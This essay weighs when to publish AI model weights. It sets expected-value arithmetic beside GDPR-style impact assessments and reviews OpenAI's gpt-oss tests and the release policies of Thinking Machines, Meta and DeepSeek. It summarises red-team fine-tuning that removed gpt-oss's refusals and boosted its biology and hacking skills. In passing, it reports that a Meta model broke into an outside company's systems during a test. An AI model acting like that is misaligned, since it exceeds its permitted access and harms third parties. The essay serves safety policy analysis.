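In an invented example, publishing a model's weights would bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years. There is a 4% chance that the model has a hazardous capability that would cost society 1,000 units. On average, releasing it now is worth

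5 × 10 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 10.

Never releasing the model is worth 0, so if those were the only choices, the developer should release it. But it could also spend a year on tests that catch 80% of hazards and raise no false alarms. It would lose the first year's benefit, and one of three things would happen:

| Outcome of waiting | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no hazard, and the developer releases it | 96% | 40 |
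| The tests catch a hazard, and the developer keeps the weights private | 3.2% | 0 |
| The tests miss a hazard, and the developer releases the model | 0.8% | 40 − 1,000 = −960 |

The average is about 31, three times the value of releasing now.

Waiting is worth so much because the developer cannot undo a mistake. If a recall could cut the loss to 100, releasing now would be worth 50 − 4 = 46, and waiting only about 38. In that case, the developer should release the model and correct problems as they appear, which it can do if the model runs on its own servers.

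| Loss from a hazard | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 31 |
| 500 | 30 | 35 |
| 353 | 36 | 36 |
| 100 | 46 | 38 |

Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the loss falls below about 353. Competition could bring it that low even without a recall, because only the harm this release adds counts. If other models would cause two-thirds of the harm anyway, the developer gains nothing by waiting. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A developer that spends a year testing a leading model may find that open rivals have caught up, but if every developer reasons this way, none will wait.

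### An impact assessment for weights

Ledgers pose a similar problem. The EDPB warns that blockchains do not allow gradual adoption and leave very little room to step back, so it wants controllers to answer a set of questions before they start using one. The GDPR also requires a formal data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Most of the EDPB's questions have a counterpart for model weights.

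| Question about a ledger | Matching question about a release |
|---|---|
| Why is a blockchain necessary, and what are the alternatives? | Who needs the weights themselves, and who only needs to use the model? |
| Would a private or permissioned chain do? | Would access through a service, or for vetted users only, do? |
| Can the personal data stay off the chain? | Can hazardous material stay out of the training data? |
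| Can people still exercise their rights later? | What could the developer still do if someone found a hazard after release? |
| What might others on the network do with the data? | What could others make of the model by fine-tuning it or giving it tools? |

The EDPB accepts a public blockchain only if at least one purpose of the processing requires public access. An equivalent rule for publishing model weights would be hard to meet. A company that wants customers to adapt its model could let them fine-tune it on the company's servers, so that purpose alone would not justify publication. Independent research into how the model works internally might be a sufficient reason to publish the weights.

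If a controller cannot reduce the risks of a blockchain enough, it can choose another design or technology. A developer that cannot reduce the risks of a release enough can keep the model on its servers. Both have this option only at the start. The EDPB suggests repeating the assessment over time for chains the controller does not control, and a shop that finds a problem can at least stop adding customers' data. A developer that reviews a release a year later can do little about the copies, so the review will mainly help with its next model.

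The GDPR's assessment is a legal duty, while most developers decide for themselves how to assess a release. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks even if they give the weights away.

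### Steps short of publication

Developers have several options between secrecy and a free download.

| Step | What stays reversible | What openness is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that include fine-tuning by the evaluator | Everything, because nobody else has the model yet | Only time, unless the results are bad |
| Access through a service | The developer can change the model, block users or shut it down | Users can't inspect the weights, run the model privately or keep it |
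| Access for vetted users | The developer can end their access, if the weights stay on its servers | Everyone else is left out, and the developer chooses who gets in |
| Staged release | Every stage before the last | Early users get less freedom, and most people have to wait |
| Capability thresholds | The decision about any model above the threshold | Harmless uses of those models, as well as dangerous ones |

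Vetting is much less reliable if the developer hands over the weights, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

An ordinary safety test checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests. It provides little evidence that an open model is safe, because users can train the refusals away. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tested it as an attacker would.

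According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat.

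Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general abilities survived.
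2. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model plant errors in published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.
3. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

The biology training helped considerably, but on OpenAI's own tests the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High", only once, by one point. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

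The hacking training barely helped. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

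OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area, and the company released it. OpenAI had earlier postponed the release over safety concerns. Özcan and colleagues saw this delay as a possible precedent for other developers, though a voluntary one without outside oversight.

In these tests, Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because they did not fine-tune the rival models. But they may have understated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools and did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also had only the methods of 2025, and an attacker can apply better ones to the same weights years later.

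Delaying a release for testing can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. In the example with a loss of 1,000, waiting a year is better than releasing immediately if the tests catch more than about 26% of hazards.

In non-binding advice to developers, the UK AI Security Institute calls testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. It ranks filtering the training data and auditing with full access to the model as the two most important techniques.

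### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. At the same time, it previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, and planned to release its weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released the Inkling-Small weights by the end of the month.

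Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that at each stage of a release it wants to choose the most open option the evidence supports. The stages can include a monitored service, fine-tuning on the company's servers and access for vetted defenders, such as people who protect computer networks. Defenders need capable models to prepare for attacks, but each expansion of access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. The company must also move through the stages quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

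Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling included a fine-tuning study and testing by four outside organisations. These covered general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might escape human control. The company also considered whether Inkling was easier to customise or use than existing models, which was useful because Wallace and colleagues admitted that their comparison of test scores left out such differences. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

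Meta has also offered a model through its service before publishing weights. MacCarthy recounts that in July 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1, the model that broke into an outside company's systems during a test, only through a service. On 15 October Meta published the 816 billion weights of a related model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

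Meta advertises Muse Spark Open for use on high-end Apple desktops. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 408 gigabytes. A regulator can't count on cloud companies to control access to it if a wealthy hobbyist can run it at home.

In September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3. This lets Meta decide later, but businesses that want to run the model themselves cannot plan for it.

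Casper and colleagues see staged deployment as a chance to notice unexpected uses and change the safeguards before full release. Staged deployment works only if the developer is willing to stop the release. A company that announces a release date for the weights along with the preview will find it harder to act on what it learns.

### DeepSeek's thresholds

In December 2026 DeepSeek published conditions for releasing model weights, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek assigns a model to one of three tiers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

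| Tier | Level of the model | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

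*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for L2 models, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and give priority to safeguards that still work after release.

DeepSeek assesses published weights separately from its website and paid service because downloaded weights do not include the service's safeguards. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that every model intended for open release must be tested without those safeguards. By itself, this test is weaker than OpenAI's, because switching off a service's filters leaves the model's trained-in refusals in place and teaches it no new skills.

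The lower threshold also moves. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80 and DeepSeek's new model scores 70, which puts it in L2. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. The policy does require DeepSeek to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as what it adds by itself. This record could show the combined effect of many small increases, but it would only help if the company acts on it.

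The ethics committee has at least seven members, from groups including DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy and product teams. It can invite outside experts. 程 considers quantifying the safety margin an open problem, and 刘 questions whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro model from Concordia AI, which published it in November.

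### The case for open weights

Supporters of open release regard it as a public good. Thinking Machines argues that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that publishing the weights lets others inspect and revise them. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings, which they normally can't do through a hosted service. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones.

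Open weights also encourage competition, because a small firm can adapt a strong model without building one. MacCarthy, who wants the government to test open models, agrees with the industry on this. The economic benefit is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to countries' output. They acknowledge that few studies examine open-weight models themselves.

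Privacy is another advantage. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. If a patient asks for their records to be erased, the hospital has one fewer outside recipient to contact.

The last argument is about power. Thinking Machines believes people should be able to shape the models they work with, and warns that without strong open models a few laboratories would hold most of the expertise. DeepSeek argues that open models reduce dependence on any single point of failure. Hedlin applies the argument to countries. Most capable open models are Chinese, and he wants the United States to develop safer ones rather than leave open models to China.

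Restricted access can answer some of these arguments. Vetted researchers can study a model on the developer's premises, and customers can fine-tune it through a hosted service. But no hosted service can give users the independence they want, because the developer can still withdraw the model. A hospital that builds its systems around a hosted model may lose access to it if the company changes its prices or closes.

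A recall power therefore has a drawback that the example left out. Suppose the fear of losing the model makes people rely on it less, and the yearly benefit falls from 10 to 7. Releasing the model now with a recall power that limits the loss to 100 is then worth 35 − 4 = 31. To the nearest unit, this equals the value of waiting a year for tests and then publishing the weights for good.

### Evidence that would justify release

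Özcan and colleagues want openness to increase with demonstrated safety. They recommend the safety case, a document in which a developer makes a precise claim about a system and supports it with evidence and reasoning. For example, a developer could claim that an attacker with $5 million and a year could not make the model give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. A claim such as "this model is safe" is too vague to test.

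To support that claim, outside evaluators with full access to the weights should try to make the model dangerous, with a budget at least as large as the attacker's. The result should fall well below the danger level, because attack methods will improve while the weights stay the same. It should also meet a fixed standard because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, many small increases in risk can add up.

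A developer that relies on data filtering needs to show that the filter worked. *Deep Ignorance* found that the effects of filtering can withstand a good deal of hostile training. But when OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, the model still did about as well in biology as a comparable one trained without that reduction.

If a model has hacking abilities, which help both attackers and defenders, the developer should also show that defenders have had time to use the model and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Thinking Machines considers the net effect on security uncertain. A period of restricted access would give defenders a head start and provide some evidence about which side benefits more.

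The amount of evidence a developer needs before release depends on the possible harm. In the example, a clean test result lowers the chance of a hazard from 4% to about 0.83%. With a loss of 1,000, release is worth 40 − 8.3, or about 32, and the developer should go ahead. With a loss of 10,000, release is worth 40 − 83 = −43, and the developer should keep the weights private. The break-even loss is 4,840.

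A test that is good enough for a model that might help with fraud may be far too weak for one that might help start a pandemic. Before publishing the second model's weights, the developer needs strong evidence that the model lacks essential knowledge or skills and that an attacker could not easily supply them, not just a failure to find a hazard. Until then, the developer can offer the model through a service and reconsider later, since better defences may eventually make the same weights safe to publish.
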